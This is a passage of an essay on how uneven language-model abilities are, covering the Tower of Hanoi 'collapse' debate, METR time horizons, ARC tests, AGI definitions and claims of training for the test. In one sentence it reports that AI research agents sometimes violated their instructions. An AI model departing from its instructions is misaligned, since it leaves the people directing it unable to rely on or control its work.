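Since one disc takes one move, this gives *M*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023, and twenty take more than a million. Each extra disc therefore roughly doubles the length of the full written solution.

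Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that answered without long reasoning. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On moderately hard ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds scored zero. The reasoning models also began to write less as the puzzles approached that size, although they had tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't prevent the collapse. This seems to count against the argument from teaching, because the model had been taught the procedure it seemed to lack.

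The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), was written mostly by the model Claude Opus, according to its acknowledgments, but its objections are worth considering. The models had to list every move, and some lists were too long for the output limit. If each move takes ten tokens, a Tower of Hanoi with thirteen discs needs about 82,000 tokens, and the models could write about 64,000. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution because the boat was too small, yet models were marked as failing when they didn't solve them. The length of a solution is also a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi requires many moves but very little thought about each, while a river-crossing puzzle can take only a dozen moves and still require a search. When asked to write a short program that would produce the moves, models could do it for sizes at which they had supposedly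 collapsed.

The limit on output can't be the whole explanation, because the models started failing on the Tower of Hanoi at sizes for which they had plenty of room. A small rate of careless errors would account for much of the rest. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it solves a puzzle with *n* discs with probability *p* raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. If *p* is 99.9%, that comes to 77% for eight discs, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. A steady error rate of one in a thousand could therefore look like a sudden loss of reasoning ability when success is plotted against the number of discs, because each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves. Careless errors would also explain why including the procedure in the prompt didn't help, since the model would already know the rule and only slip in applying it.

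In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues tested something close to this explanation. They split the twenty-disc puzzle into single moves, asked a language model for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The system completed more than a million moves without an error. People had designed the division into steps, and ordinary software kept track of the discs, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can do this unaided. But a person doing the puzzle doesn't have to remember where the discs are either, because she can see them.

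So the collapse was a real failure, but Shojaee and colleagues misdescribed it. The models could write a method down as a program but could not carry it out step by step for very long without a mistake, which is still a curious weakness in a computer.

### Unreliable in new places

Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that this sort of unreliability has persisted as models have improved. One of her examples comes from another Apple study. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. All the models in the study did substantially worse when the researchers added irrelevant remarks like the one about size. A model that subtracts the five is following a pattern learned from school problems, in which every number usually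 matters. Schoolchildren learn that pattern too, but one would expect a system that excels at advanced mathematics to have lost it.

Mitchell thinks that such errors and the models' failures to generalise show that whatever internal models of the world they have are not like ours. This seems to describe the difference correctly, but many of her examples are from older models, and she gives no measure of whether the errors are becoming rarer. The unevenness had not disappeared by late 2026. The best models still dropped to 85.8% on DeepMind's elementary questions when they had to be right consistently. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that in November the business professor Ethan Mollick, who is enthusiastic about the technology, called Anthropic's newest model "jagged AGI".

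The research organisation METR has measured reliability in a way that allows comparison over time. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and defines a task's length as the time skilled people take to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five. In November 2025 METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a wide margin of error, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

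These figures imply a rather flat curve. METR assumes that the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* has the form

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 289 minutes and a success rate of 80% at 27 minutes, *k* is about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of about two minutes. One should not take that last number too literally, because it extends the curve well past the data it rests on, and people fail some of these tasks too. But it helps to explain how a model can do half a day's work on one occasion and bungle a five-minute job on another.

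The 80% horizon has also been growing. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that it was doubling about every four months. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long as its 80% horizon, a gap of about 3.4 doublings. If that pace continued, a later model would be 80% reliable at tasks of nearly five hours about fourteen months after Opus 4.5 managed them half the time. On this evidence, unreliability on such tasks is a difference of degree that shrinks with more training of broadly the same sort. It is much less clear whether such training will also eliminate the last few per cent of failures.

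### Research questions without an answer key

METR's tasks and ARC's puzzles have answers that a program can check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions without such answers. Kirgis and colleagues took the questions from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not have memorised the results or found them online. They ran the models in general-purpose agent programs rather than software built for the task, and asked the papers' original authors to review what the agents wrote.

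The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, including writing the code, running the experiments and producing complete papers. The original authors rejected both papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result. They also read the full records of the agents' work and found that the agents had sometimes violated their instructions and that the same kinds of failure recurred.

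Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers knew the subject better than anyone, but they had also answered the same question themselves and may have preferred their own approach. NeurIPS rejects roughly three-quarters of the papers people submit, so a rejection doesn't show that the agents are worse than human researchers in general. The agents' failure in the part of the work that gives no feedback on progress is more informative. It fits Sutskever's complaint that models lack a good sense of how a long task is going, and also the models' rapid progress in mathematics, where answers are easier to check.

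### A profile in place of a single score

Such uneven abilities are a reason to draw up a complete list, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did in October 2025 in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from the statistics of human test results. It has ten abilities, each worth ten per cent: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. They divide each ability into narrower ones and test these with questions like those psychologists give to people.

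GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this perhaps the most serious gap, because a system without such storage has to relearn its surroundings each time. They regard very long context windows as a workaround for the missing ability.

This zero is the clearest numerical support for the teachability objection, but it partly reflects how companies deploy their models, and Google's experiments with a model that "sleeps" suggest that it need not last. The total of 57% means less, because giving each ability ten per cent is a convention. The theory also groups abilities by how they go together in people, and in models they often don't, so the total has the same problem as a mental age. The profile is still useful because its scores can be read separately.

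Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject the comparison altogether because, they argue, human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made us good at what our survival required, such as walking and seeing, and we don't notice how much lies outside that range. Magnus Carlsen is often considered the best chess player in history, but an ordinary computer can beat him easily. In their view, he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it as a species.

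Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses being general with being perfect at everything. They say a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method does better than every other when results are averaged over all possible problems.

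The theorem is true but doesn't help much here, because most of the problems it averages over are random, with no pattern to learn, and being bad at those doesn't matter. Hassabis and Musk can still hold that people are general over the problems the world actually contains. Goldfeder and colleagues are more convincing about what follows for machines. If people are specialists too, a jagged profile is no sign of a defective mind, and some of a model's profile looks jagged only because we take our own as flat.

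They propose to judge a system by how quickly it can learn new tasks, which is where critics think today's models are weakest. So they don't conclude that models and people are much alike. Hendrycks's profile is also still useful despite their argument. They object that a human standard is too narrow to define general intelligence, but anyone asking how machines differ from people has to use one.

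### Moving goalposts or training for the test?

Defenders of language models often complain that whenever a machine passes a test, sceptics say the test never measured intelligence and propose another. This is partly true. Keller and Eisenmann recall that BERT, a forerunner of today's models, came close to 100% on SQuAD and GLUE, two tests of language understanding, much sooner than researchers had expected. Researchers wrote harder replacements, and newer models soon mastered those too.

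Replacing a test is not unfair in itself. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. It repeated this in September, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the model that marked the arrival of AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports both views. ARC Prize also kept the same aim across versions of the test, which was to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

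Critics do move the goalposts when they treat a failure as strong evidence and the later success as none, which is inconsistent with Bayes' theorem. Anyone who cited ARC scores of 5% to show that models cannot reason about new problems should change their mind at least somewhat at 97.5%, or explain why the way the later score was achieved makes it uninformative.

The usual reason given is that developers trained for the test, and in several cases they could have done so. Mitchell mentions that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, but much worse on later ones. In 2024 GPT-4 also matched people on published false-belief questions, which it may have seen in training. When another group wrote new questions, it scored about ten percentage points below people, though still much better than chance. Memorisation had inflated its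 score but did not account for all of it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic did not explain its model's jump to 30% on ARC-AGI-3, and calls training on data chosen for such tasks a plausible factor.

A system can do well on ARC's puzzles through narrow preparation. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is higher than the previous year's competition winner scored on the private puzzles, and nobody would credit such a small network with general intelligence. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Part of that gap was probably due to the harness, but if the model had solved the grids through a general ability to cope with novelty, more of its success should have carried over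 to the games.

Other successes are hard to explain this way. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. No developer could train a model on the answer to an open problem in mathematics. By the argument from teaching, preparation also doesn't count against a model. Schools prepare pupils for exams, and we don't conclude that the pupils lack the capacity, as long as they can also do things that weren't on the exam.

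Evidence that every new kind of task needs its own round of training would count against the argument. Sutskever's student with 10,000 hours of practice fits that pattern, and so far the ARC series mostly does too. Scores start near the bottom with each new version and climb within months or years. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing something new. The most informative results will be the first-day scores of models that companies finished before anyone outside ARC Prize had seen the tasks, run in a harness that lets them keep their reasoning. If these models do about as well as an ordinary person who has never seen the tasks either, it will be hard to argue that they were trained for the test. If they start near zero and reach 90% by the following winter, both sides will cite the result as support for their view.
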